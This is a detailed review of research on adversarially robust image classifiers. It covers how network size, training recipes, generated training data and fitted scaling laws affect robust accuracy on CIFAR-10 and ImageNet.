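In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), Gowal, Qin and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 150 robust models on CIFAR-10 to find out which choices affect robustness. They varied the width and depth of WideResNets trained with ten-step PGD at ℓ∞ ε = 8/255. Larger networks were more robust, and adding depth helped more than adding width for the same number of parameters. WideResNet-46-15 beat WideResNet-28-20 by 0.96 points, though they are about the same size and both took about five hours to train.

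The gains from size were modest. WideResNet-28-10, with 36 million parameters, averaged 50.80% over ten training runs. WideResNet-34-20, with 186 million, reached 52.91%, so about five times the parameters added 2.1 points. Testing the small network with weights averaged over the course of training added 1.41 points and took almost no extra computation. Switching to the TRADES loss added 1.11 points, and replacing the usual activation function with a smoother one added 0.8.

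Combining these changes in WideResNet-70-16, which has 267 million parameters, gave 57.20% accuracy under AutoAttack, 3.46 points above the previous best without extra data. In a network the same size as the previous best model, the improvement was 3.12 points, so the larger network added about a third of a point. Model size mattered more when Gowal and colleagues added 500,000 extra images.

Whether width helps at all depends on λ, the weight on the TRADES penalty, which researchers often leave at its usual value of 6. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) traced robust accuracy to clean accuracy and perturbation stability, the share of images on which no allowed perturbation changes the network's answer, right or wrong. The balance between the two depends on λ.

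At λ = 6, doubling the width of WideResNet-34-5 raised clean accuracy from 84.44% to 84.90% but lowered stability from 68.27% to 67.25%. Robust accuracy slipped from 54.45% to 54.18%, a difference within the variation between runs. The wider network did better only with a heavier penalty:

| Width multiplier (WideResNet-34) | Robust accuracy at λ = 6 | Best λ | Robust accuracy at best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
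| 1 | 47.81% | 9 | 48.01% |
| 5 | 54.45% | 12 | 55.61% |
| 10 | 54.18% | 18 | 56.43% |

These are PGD-20 figures at ℓ∞ ε = 8/255. The improvement persisted under AutoAttack, where a width-10 network with an automatically adjusted λ scored 54.73%, compared with 53.08% for the standard TRADES model. Even with the best settings, the gains from added width shrink quickly. Going from width 1 to width 5 multiplies the parameters by about 25 and adds 7.6 points, while going from 5 to 10 multiplies them by about 4 and adds 0.8.

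Researchers had usually tuned λ on a small network, because tuning takes a lot of compute, and reused the value on a large one. This makes width look less useful than it is. It may also explain part of the advantage that Gowal and colleagues found for depth, since they compared network shapes using plain adversarial training, which corresponds to λ = 1 in a generalised version of the objective. Using that version, Wu and colleagues found that width 10 did slightly worse than width 5 at λ = 1 (50.12% against 50.87%) but better at λ = 2 (55.78% against 54.10%).

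They also offer a theoretical reason why wide networks are less stable. For a fully connected network of width m and depth H whose weights stay close to their starting values, they prove that the length of the loss gradient with respect to the image is at most of order √(mH). With a larger gradient, a perturbation of a given size can raise the loss further. But this is only an upper bound, and it grows just as fast with depth as with width, so it can't explain why adding depth should work better than adding width. More persuasively, they found that wider networks generally did have larger input gradients during training on CIFAR-10.

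### Gains at the same size on ImageNet

For transformers, the recipe made such a difference that early comparisons were misleading. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, adversarially trained XCiT-S12, a transformer with 26 million parameters, using the procedure that its designers had chosen for standard training. It kept 28.70% accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ ε = 4/255, well below the 35.51% of a ResNet-50 of similar size. They then made three changes:

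- Raising ε gradually over the first ten passes through the data added 0.66 points.
- Dropping the heavy augmentations, such as blending two training images into one, added 9.42.
- Making weight decay, a penalty on large weights, ten times as strong added 3.00.

Robust accuracy was 41.78%, and clean accuracy was slightly higher than before. Heavy augmentation helps transformers in standard training, but Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that attacked images already make the task so hard that distorting them further uses up model capacity with little benefit.

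Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, showed that heavy augmentation can help if adversarial training starts from a network that already classifies clean images well. They also changed the stem, the first part of the network, to a convolutional one. A ViT normally turns each image patch into a vector in one step, while a convolutional stem does this gradually through several small convolutional layers and adds very few parameters. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ ε = 4/255 for ViT-S and for ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, after each successive change. All four models have between 22 and 29 million parameters.

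| Training procedure (changes accumulate) | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-T, conv. stem | ViT-S | ViT-S, conv. stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, light augmentation, 50 passes | 37.1% | 37.6% | 31.8% | 34.4% |
| Start from a standard-trained network | 41.6% | 42.2% | 39.1% | 44.3% |
| Heavy augmentation | 46.5% | 47.5% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| 300 passes instead of 50 | 48.6% | 49.5% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

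The ViT gained nothing from heavy augmentation until it also trained for longer. With one more attack step in training, ConvNeXt-T with the new stem reached 50.16%. RobArch-L, which came from an earlier study of robust design choices and has 3.6 times as many parameters, reached 48.92%.

The stem mattered even more for attacks that the networks had not trained on. Under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 2, the new stem raised the fully trained ConvNeXt-T's accuracy from 38.0% to 48.4%. ConvNeXt-B, which is three times the size, scored 48.5% with the old stem after 50 passes.

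Larger input images at test time can also help, even though the extra pixels make an attack with a fixed ℓ∞ budget stronger. Singh and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt-B on images 224 pixels wide. Under attack at ε = 4/255, its accuracy was 56.1% at that width and 57.3% on images 256 pixels wide. The benefit fades as the budget grows. At 8/255, the same model's accuracy fell from 30.4% at 224 pixels to 27.9% at 320.

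Neither training recipes nor architecture rankings carry over reliably between datasets. Mo and colleagues found that doubling the training time did not help transformers on CIFAR-10 and may have hurt them. On CIFAR-10, their ResNet-50 reached 49.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ ε = 8/255, compared with 43.98% for Swin-Ti, a transformer of similar size. At the same ε on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger images than CIFAR-10, Swin-Ti reached 71.80% and ResNet-50 reached 61.00%.

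### What size adds once the recipe is good

Larger models still reach higher robust accuracy when the training recipe is roughly constant. The table gives robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ ε = 4/255, with parameter counts in brackets. Singh and colleagues trained the ConvNeXt and ViT models for 50 epochs with the convolutional stem. The XCiT models come from Debenedetti and colleagues.

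| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 47.5% (29M) | 52.4% (50M) | 54.4% (89M) |
| ViT | 44.0% (23M) | 48.8% (40M) | 52.6% (87M) |
| XCiT | 41.8% (26M) | 45.2% (46M) | 47.6% (104M) |

Moving from the small to the medium model adds about 6 points per doubling of parameters for ConvNeXt and ViT, and about 4 for XCiT. Moving from medium to large adds between 2 and 3.3 points per doubling. Three sizes per family are too few to show where the gains would end.

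The XCiT results also qualify the claim that robustness depends more on model size than ordinary accuracy does. From the smallest model to the largest, robust accuracy rose by 5.8 percentage points, while clean accuracy under standard training rose by only 2.3, from 80.36% to 82.65%. But the relative reductions in error were similar, at about 10% under attack and about 12% on clean images with standard training.

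A larger model may need a stronger attack in training to become more robust than a smaller one. Debenedetti and colleagues first trained the largest XCiT against a one-step attack, as they had the smaller ones, and it reached 43.78% accuracy under AutoAttack, below the medium model. It had scored above the medium model under a ten-step PGD attack. Training it against a two-step attack instead gave the 47.6% in the table.

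In Singh and colleagues' results, a larger network is a better use of a fixed amount of computation than longer training. The small ConvNeXt needs 4.6 billion operations to process an image and the medium one needs 8.8 billion, so training the small network for 300 passes takes about three times as much computation as training the medium one for 50. Yet the small network reached 49.5% and the medium one 52.4%. The large ConvNeXt reached 54.4% after 50 passes, using a little under 60% of the computation spent on the small network's adversarial training. These comparisons exclude the standard training that produced the starting weights.

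## How much does more training data help?

On CIFAR-10, extra training data has raised robust accuracy more than extra parameters have. WideResNet-70-16 reaches about 57% under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ ε = 8/255 when trained only on the 50,000 original images. With 50 million generated images and a longer training run, the same network reaches almost 71%. Multiplying a WideResNet's parameters by five added about 2 points. But extra images stop helping when the network is too small or the training run is too short.

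### Why robustness can take more examples

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a wide residual network that classified CIFAR-10's training images almost perfectly under attack. Its accuracy on test images was about 87% without an attack but only 47% with one. This gap led them to suspect that 50,000 training images were enough for ordinary accuracy but too few for robustness.

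They then proved that such a gap can exist, using a very simple kind of data. Each "image" is a list of d numbers. One class has the average image θ and the other has −θ, and every example is its class average plus random noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The length of θ is √d, so a typical coordinate has size 1, while σ can be as large as a small constant times d^(1/4). One labelled example is then enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error on clean data. For at most 1% error under an ℓ∞ attack, with ε up to 1/4 but not vanishingly small, it is enough to have

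$$n \ge C\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

examples, where C is a constant. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d, up to another constant, no learning algorithm does noticeably better than guessing.

An example with invented numbers shows where the √d comes from. Let d be 10,000, let every coordinate of θ be +1 or −1, and let σ be 5. A classifier built from one training example uses that example as its weights. It multiplies each weight by the matching coordinate of a new image, adds the products, and predicts the class from the sign of the total. The weights are mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels in the total when the new image is clean. For a clean image of the same class as the training example, the total averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so its sign is almost always right.

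An attacker can make the noise in the weights add up. With ε = 0.5, the attacker moves each coordinate against its weight, which lowers the total by half the sum of the weights' absolute values, or about 20,000. Averaging 25 examples cuts the noise in each weight from 5 to 1, and the same attack then lowers the total by only about 5,800. The number of examples needed to reduce the noise to a fixed level is proportional to σ², and σ grows as d^(1/4), so the number of examples grows as √d.

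A better algorithm can't avoid this. With only a few examples, every coordinate of the best available estimate of θ is smaller than ε. The attacker can therefore subtract that estimate from inputs in one class and add it to inputs in the other, after which nothing the algorithm has learned can distinguish the two classes.

The size of the gap depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied examples whose coordinates are all either +1 or −1. Rounding each value to the nearer of the two undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. A similar rounding layer greatly reduced the data needed on MNIST, whose digits are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. The theorem therefore makes a shortage of data a plausible explanation for poor robustness on CIFAR-10, but it does not give the number of images needed to fix it.

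### Robust overfitting

The shortage also shows up during training. Longer standard training rarely hurts test performance, so developers usually train for as long as they can. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that longer adversarial training can reduce test accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under ten-step PGD at ℓ∞ ε = 8/255 peaked at 56.8% soon after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates). By the end of training it had dropped to 48.6%, even though the loss on attacked training images was still falling. They called this robust overfitting. Accuracy under attack also fell from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100, and from 37.3% to 14.5% on ImageNet at ε = 4/255.

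The simplest remedy for robust overfitting is early stopping, which means keeping the weights from the point where robust accuracy on held-out images was highest. Its effect is large enough to cast doubt on earlier comparisons of training methods. With early stopping, plain PGD training matched the published result for TRADES (56.8% against 56.6%), while a TRADES run that Rice and colleagues let continue to the end fell to 49.4%. Changing the size of the network did not prevent robust overfitting, and regularisation and stronger augmentation did not improve much on early stopping. Only adding unlabelled images sometimes produced a better network, although its accuracy varied widely from one pass through the training data to the next.

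### Unlabelled photographs

Improving robustness may not require many more labels, which are expensive to collect. A robust classifier has to give the same answer for every perturbation of an image within the allowed budget, and training can encourage this consistency even on unlabeled images.

In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) added 500,000 photographs to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The photographs came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection that was also the source of CIFAR-10. The researchers used one classifier to select the 50,000 photographs most likely to belong to each class, and removed any that were close to a test image. They labeled the photographs with another classifier, an ordinary one trained on CIFAR-10, and then trained WideResNet-28-10 with TRADES on all 550,000 images.

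Adversarial training on the enlarged dataset gave 62.5% robust accuracy under the strongest PGD attack tested, compared with 55.4% for the earlier TRADES model. Clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. Standard training on the same dataset gave 0% robust accuracy, so the added photographs improved robustness only when combined with adversarial training.

Wrong labels do little harm. Suppose the first classifier in the Gaussian model mislabels a third of the new examples. When the second classifier averages them, the wrong third cancels half of the right two-thirds, so the class average shrinks to a third of its true size. The noise in the average also shrinks as examples are added, so the second classifier can still estimate θ if it has enough of them. Carmon and colleagues proved that unlabelled examples close the gap in this model, and *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires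 More Unlabeled Data* (2019) contains a similar result.

In experiments, extra unlabelled images have improved robustness almost as much as labelled ones. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, Carmon and colleagues added 531,000 images without their labels and raised accuracy under PGD at ℓ∞ ε = 4/255 from 75.3% to 86.0%. With the true labels, accuracy was 86.4%. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports that unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement from the same number of labelled images.

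On CIFAR-10, the gains from adding photographs diminished as the dataset grew. The first 100,000 gave about half the benefit of all 500,000, although Carmon and colleagues warn that tuning problems make the trend hard to interpret.

### Generated images

Few datasets have a larger collection like Tiny Images to draw extra photographs from, and its creators later withdrew Tiny Images because it contained offensive pictures. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) replaced the photographs with images from a generative model trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The best results came from a denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. An ordinary classifier then labelled the generated images.

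Generated images help even though the generator has no photographs that the classifier lacks. This is probably because the generator's design supplies assumptions about how images vary, and its output fills gaps between the training images. Gowal and colleagues compared the generated images with real ones, using the features of a standard image network. About 29% of the DDPM images were closest to an image in the training set, and another 29% were closest to one in the test set, which the generator had never seen. Blends of two training images, a common form of augmentation, were closest to a training image 90% of the time. A WideResNet-28-10 trained only on a million DDPM images reached 58.43% robust accuracy, compared with 54.44% when trained only on the real images.

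Small networks also improved. With 100 million DDPM images and longer training, the robust accuracy of ResNet-18, the smallest model tested, rose from 50.64% to 58.50%, higher than that of the best WideResNet-70-16 trained without extra data.

*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) combined generated images with CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, and with averaging the model's weights over training. Without generated images, CutMix and weight averaging beat the previous best by about 3 points. With a million DDPM images, CutMix added only 0.6 points. The same year, Sehwag and colleagues reached 60.60% with WideResNet-34-10 and 10 million images from a diffusion model.

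The largest gain came from a newer image generator. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) kept almost the same training procedure but switched to the elucidating diffusion model (EDM), a 2022 design that produces more realistic images. They gave EDM the desired class as an input, so the images came with labels. The table lists results for WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ ε = 8/255, under AutoAttack or a slightly stronger combination that includes it.

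| Extra training images | Trained by | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | DeepMind's 2020 study | 57.14% |
| 500,000 photographs | DeepMind's 2020 study | 65.87% |
| 1 million from DDPM | Gowal and colleagues | 63.58% |
| 1 million from DDPM, with CutMix | Rebuffi and colleagues | 64.20% |
| 100 million from DDPM | Gowal and colleagues | 66.10% |
| 1 million from EDM | Wang and colleagues | 65.54% |
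| 5 million from EDM | Wang and colleagues | 67.92% |
| 50 million from EDM | Wang and colleagues | 70.69% |

A million EDM images thus helped about as much as half a million photographs, and almost as much as 100 million images from the older generator. The models in the rows with more images were also trained for longer, so the differences between rows aren't due to data alone. On CIFAR-100, the same network reached 30.03% without extra data and 42.67% with 50 million EDM images.

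### How image quality changes the gain

The usual measure of image quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the mean and spread of the features a fixed network extracts from real and generated images. Lower values mean the two sets are more alike. Gowal and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-10 with a million images from each of five sources. Without these images, the network averaged 54.44%.

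| Source of the extra images | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise fitted to each class | 117.62 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 60.73% |

Even the first source, which produces coloured blurs, helped a little. Robust accuracy mostly rises as FID falls, but StyleGAN2 raised it by 2.6 points less than DDPM did, despite having a lower FID. Gowal and colleagues saw a sign that StyleGAN2 had slightly memorised the training set. Of its images, 28.1% had their nearest neighbour in the training set and 27.2% in the test set, while the two shares were almost equal for DDPM. That small difference is unlikely to explain the whole 2.6-point gap.

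Wang and colleagues varied image quality within one generator, EDM, by changing the number of denoising steps. With five steps, the FID was 35.54 and WideResNet-28-10 reached 57.78% robust accuracy. Ten steps lowered the FID to 2.48 and raised robust accuracy to 62.81%, and 20 steps gave 1.82 and 63.35%. Most of the benefit therefore came from removing bad images, and going from 10 to 20 steps added about half a point.

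Labels affect robustness separately from FID. When EDM generated images without a class input and a classifier labeled them, training on the best images (FID 1.96) gave a robust accuracy of only 62.45%. The ten-step images had a worse FID, but their labels came from the generator, and training on them gave 62.81%.

### Transformers overtake WideResNets

WideResNets held the top CIFAR rankings for years, and a common explanation was that transformers need more data than CIFAR's 50,000 training images. Wu, Song and colleagues tested this in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (AAAI 2025) by training ViTs on Wang and colleagues' 50 million EDM images. Their ViTs split each 32×32-pixel image into 2×2-pixel patches. In the table, an epoch is 50,000 images from any source, and robust accuracy is measured on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ ε = 8/255.

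| Model | Parameters | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267M | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85M | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85M | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302M | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302M | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

When both were trained equally long, ViT-B/2 beat WideResNet-70-16 by 0.6 points with a third of the parameters and a little over half the computation per image. ViT-L/2 reached 74.97%, which also beat the 73.71% that Bartoldson and colleagues had reached with 300 million better images, but about 2.8 points of its score came from training it five times as long. On CIFAR-100, ViT-L/2 reached 44.07%.

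A generator trained on the same 50,000 photographs could make up for the transformers' shortage of data. The shortage wasn't the whole problem, though. Wu and colleagues' ViT-B/2, trained only on CIFAR-10's own images, kept 56.85% accuracy under 40-step PGD. Wang and colleagues' WideResNet-28-10, also trained without generated images, peaked at 55.66% under the same kind of attack. The transformer was clearly behind only on clean images, with 77.16% against 84.55%. Mo and colleagues' ViT-B, by contrast, had fitted even its training images poorly when it started from random weights.

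The optimiser probably accounts for part of that difference. With stochastic gradient descent, the usual choice for WideResNets, ViT-B/2 reached only 75.06% clean accuracy even with 50 million generated images. The table's ViTs used Lion, a newer optimiser that barely changed WideResNet-28-10's robust accuracy (67.42% instead of 67.31%). Earlier conclusions about transformers and small datasets had therefore not separated the effect of too few images from that of an unsuitable training procedure.

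### When do synthetic images stop helping?

The gains from more data flatten early for a small network with a fixed amount of training. Wang and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-10 for 400 epochs with different numbers of EDM-generated images and recorded AutoAttack accuracy at the best point in training and at the end.

| Generated images | Best | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
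| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Robust overfitting has disappeared by 500,000 images, which supports the view that it comes from too little data. Rebuffi and colleagues had seen the same with 500,000 photographs. Using a hundred times as many images as that adds less than 2 points.

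This plateau is partly due to short training. A run of 400 epochs processes 20 million images, of which about 14 million are generated, so it can't use every image in a set of 50 million. With 20 million generated images, training the same network for 1,600 epochs instead of 400 raised its accuracy from 63.84% to 67.10%, whereas without generated images, doubling the training time had made it slightly worse. Another 800 epochs added only 0.2 points, but the larger WideResNet-70-16 reached 70.69%, so the smaller network was apparently limited by its capacity rather than by the number of images. Capacity also seems to limit the benefit on ImageNet, where DDPM images helped Gowal and colleagues' ResNet-152 slightly and their ResNet-50 hardly at all.

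The quality of the generator also limits how much generated data helps. Gowal and colleagues trained one network only on BigGAN images, and it correctly classified 43.34% of attacked CIFAR-10 test images but about 95% of attacked new BigGAN images. It had learned to be robust on a narrower, easier set of images, and adding more BigGAN images would not fix that. With DDPM images, the gap was under 6 points. Good generated images can almost replace the originals. In Wu and colleagues' tests, ViT-B/2 was most accurate under 40-step PGD when 90% of its training images were generated (73.77%), and only slightly less accurate when all of them were (73.56%).

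Recent work on other kinds of training also suggests limits to the benefit of more data. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) examines ordinary accuracy and finds that synthetic images help most when classifiers can barely tell them from real ones and still have room to improve. On the CIFAR datasets, the most accurate network gained least. Robust accuracy has far more room to improve, which may be why it has kept rising with synthetic data for longer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with a mathematical guarantee against small perturbations, cites a CIFAR-10 measurement in which each doubling of the training set added about 5 points of guaranteed accuracy. At that rate, each 5-point gain requires twice as many new images as the one before, which according to the survey probably can't continue indefinitely.

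The alternative to adding more data is to make better use of the existing images. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) introduces a training method and tests it with 50,000 generated images. On CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 reached 36.20% accuracy under AutoAttack with this method, compared with 30.98% for an earlier method, UIAT. Wang and colleagues had reached 35.65% with the same architecture and a million images, though the training setups differ.

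A diffusion model's internal features can also improve robustness, in addition to the images it generates. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) took the features that a diffusion model computes while it removes noise from an image. They added a term to the training loss that rewards the classifier for producing similar features on the attacked version of that image. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 1 million, 20 million and 50 million EDM images, using the same diffusion model that had generated them, and found consistent improvements in both clean and robust accuracy. This means that training on even 50 million generated images had not given the classifier everything useful that the diffusion model had learned from 50,000 photographs.

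## What do fitted scaling laws predict?

Two groups have fitted scaling laws to adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Both laws predict that, at the scales tried so far, ten times the training compute adds roughly one to three percentage points of robust accuracy. They differ at much larger scales, where one law predicts that robust accuracy keeps rising without limit and the other predicts that it levels off at about 84% with the best generated images the researchers had, or about 90% with perfect ones. Much of this difference comes from the type of formula each group chose to fit.

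### Accuracy as a power of compute

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10 and tested them with AutoAttack at ℓ∞ ε = 8/255. They varied six parts of the training recipe, whose options multiply to 320:

- Network size, from WideResNet-28-10 (36 million parameters) to WideResNet-70-16 (266 million), with two sizes in between.
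- The activation function, either the usual ReLU or the smoother GELU.
- The loss, either plain adversarial training or TRADES.
- The number of attack steps during training (1, 2, 5, 7 or 10).
- The length of training, either 100 epochs or 400 epochs with weight averaging.
- The data, either CIFAR-10's own images or those plus a million generated ones.

The runs covered about a hundredfold range of training compute. Debenedetti and colleagues divided this range into 19 bins, kept the most robust model in each bin, and fitted a power law to the winners:

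$$\text{accuracy} = C \times \text{FLOPs}^{\,0.01}.$$

The fit has an R² of 0.76, so compute accounts for about three quarters of the variation among the winners. Ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.023, so a model at 60% would rise to 61.4%. A hundred times the compute would raise it to 62.8%, but electricity use and carbon emissions grow almost in proportion to compute.

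With an exponent of 0.01, raising accuracy from 60% to 70%, a factor of 7/6, takes (7/6)^100, or about five million, times the compute. This figure is very sensitive to rounding. An exponent published as 0.01 could be anything from 0.005, which gives about 25 trillion times the compute, to 0.015, which gives about 29,000 times.

The published constant, C = 50.86, doesn't work with raw FLOPs. The largest runs took around 4 × 10^19 FLOPs, for which the formula gives 80%, but the best of the 320 models reached only 60.14%. With FLOPs counted in trillions, the formula gives about 60%, so the constant probably assumes trillions or a similar unit. The ratios above are safer to rely on because they don't depend on the unit.

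The curve is so flat partly because much of the extra compute went into more attack steps, longer training and larger networks, while the dataset never grew beyond about a million images. Debenedetti and colleagues note that accuracy rose faster with compute when they used the generated images. Later results also suggest that the law describes these training recipes and not adversarial training in general. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WideResNet-94-16 to 73.71% with about 34 times the compute of the largest of the 320 runs. For that much extra compute, the power law predicts an increase from 60.14% to about 62.3%. Most of the difference must come from other changes, above all far more images of better quality.

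### Which parts of the recipe matter most

To rank the six choices, Debenedetti and colleagues trained a set of decision trees to predict a model's robust accuracy from its recipe. They trained the trees on 70% of the runs, and the predictions for the other 30% were accurate. The most informative inputs were whether the recipe used generated images, which loss it used, and how many parameters the network had.

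The ranking changes with the data. Robust accuracy varied widely with the loss and with weight averaging when training used no generated images. Adding generated images made those choices matter less and network size matter more, which agrees with Gowal and colleagues' finding that larger networks gain more from extra images. The ranking also depends on the options tested. These were no generated images or one fixed set of a million, so the results don't show how much a better or larger set would add.

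In one of their 320 runs, Debenedetti and colleagues followed a recipe that had given Gowal and colleagues 63.58% with a million generated images, but they got 59.92%. They had written their own training code, and they could not find the cause when they checked it against the published code. Under their power law, a hundredfold increase in compute adds less than 3 points at this level, so the unexplained 3.66-point difference between two implementations of the same recipe is larger than the effect of the study's whole range of compute. They also ran each recipe only once, so the study has no estimate of the variation between runs.

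### A formula with size, data and image quality

Bartoldson and colleagues varied the size of the network and the amount and quality of the data. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on synthetic images from seven sources. Five were versions of EDM with different numbers of denoising steps. The other two were newer generators, PFGM++ and a diffusion model with discriminator guidance (DG), in which a second network steers the images towards realism. The FID of the images ranged from 35.54 for the crudest EDM setting to 1.65 for DG.

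Training sets had 5, 10 or 30 million images, and four of the better sources also had sets of 70 or 100 million. The networks saw almost every image only once, so increasing D in the formula means adding new images rather than repeating old ones. The group first tuned the learning rate and batch size for each dataset size, which removes a common cause of large runs looking worse than they should. All of the more than 230 training runs used TRADES with ten attack steps at ε = 8/255.

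The main formula adds two quality terms to the standard form for a scaling law:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E', \qquad B' = B\,(1+\text{FID})^{\zeta}, \qquad E' = E\,(1+\text{FID})^{\epsilon}.$$

L is the TRADES loss on test images under a 40-step PGD attack, N the number of parameters and D the number of training images. (The exponent ϵ has nothing to do with the perturbation budget ε.) The fitted values are:

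| A | B | E | α | β | ϵ | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.69 | 9.89 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.16 | −0.28 |

With perfect images, FID is 0, both brackets equal 1, and the formula reduces to the standard form. Worse images raise E', the irreducible loss, because ϵ is positive, and lower B' because ζ is negative. This makes sense if each further batch of poor images gives the network less to learn, so that the curve flattens sooner and at a higher loss.

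The group first fitted A, B, E, α and β to the runs on DG images, then held those values fixed and fitted the two quality exponents to runs on three EDM sources. The formula predicted the losses well for two held-out sources, PFGM++ and an EDM setting with an FID of 14.26. It fitted poorly when the group included the lowest-quality images.

To get from loss to accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to the models trained on DG images:

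$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L.$$

### Checking the formula against the record model

WideResNet-94-16 has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images with an FID of about 1.65. It lies outside the data behind the formula, since the largest network there had 316 million parameters and the largest DG training set 100 million images. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The quality terms use 1 + FID = 2.65. Raising this to the power 0.16 gives 1.169, so E' = 0.48 × 1.169 = 0.561. Raising it to the power −0.28 gives 0.761, so B' = 9.89 × 0.761 = 7.53.
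2. The model-size term is 6.69 / (366 million)^0.24 = 0.059.
3. The data term is 7.53 / (500 million)^0.23 = 0.075.
4. The total loss is 0.561 + 0.059 + 0.075 = 0.695.
5. The accuracy is 1.2575 − 0.7496 × 0.695, or about 73.7%.

The model's accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.71%, close to the formula's prediction. However, the formula predicts accuracy under PGD, which is usually about a point higher than under AutoAttack. The model's PGD accuracy was therefore probably nearer 74.7%, which would make the prediction about a point too low.

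The run also differed from the runs used for the fit. One training image in eight came from CIFAR-10, which may have helped, and the 500 million generated images included repeats because they came from a set of only 300 million. Rounding in the published constants can also shift the prediction by about a point. An error of a point or so is still small for a run with almost six times the compute of the largest run in the fit.

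The size and data terms contribute only 0.134 of the total loss of 0.695. If N and D grew without limit, those terms would vanish and leave a loss of 0.561, which the line converts to 83.7%. So infinite scale would add 10 points at this image quality. With perfect images as well, the remaining loss would be 0.48, which gives 89.8%.

Better images would also help at the present scale. With the same network and number of images, reducing the FID to 0 raises the predicted accuracy from 73.7% to 78.0%. But an FID of 0 has to mean an endless supply of new images that are statistically identical to real ones. A generator that only copied the 50,000 training photographs would also have an FID close to 0, but its images would be no more useful than the photographs.

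### How to divide a fixed amount of compute

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger network on fewer images or a smaller one on more. Since training takes about 7,822 FLOPs per parameter per image, a rule that stayed within 1% of the measured count for every run, fixing the compute fixes the product ND. Call that product K, so that D = K/N. The part of the loss that depends on N is then

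$$\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'N^{\beta}}{K^{\beta}}.$$

The first term falls as the network grows, and the second rises because fewer images are left for it. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B'}{D^{\beta}},$$

which means that at the best split, a 1% larger network and 1% more images would lower the loss equally. Solving for N and D gives

$$N^{*} = G\,K^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D^{*} = \frac{1}{G}\,K^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B'}\right)^{1/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

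Since α and β are almost equal, both powers are close to one half. With four times the compute, the network should be about twice as large and train on about twice as many images. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found a similar rule for language models in 2022.

The table applies these formulas to images with an FID of 1.65.

| Training FLOPs | Best number of parameters | Best number of images | Predicted robust accuracy (PGD) |
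|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 65 million | 200 million | 70.0% |
| 10^21 | 200 million | 640 million | 73.3% |
| 10^22 | 620 million | 2.1 billion | 75.7% |
| 10^23 | 1.9 billion | 6.7 billion | 77.6% |
| 10^24 | 5.9 billion | 22 billion | 79.1% |

The largest run behind the fit used about 2.5 × 10^20 FLOPs, so all but the top row are extrapolations in compute. Each tenfold increase removes 24% of the loss that scale can remove, and halving that loss takes about 370 times the compute. (Bartoldson and colleagues put the cost of matching people at about 10^30 FLOPs.)

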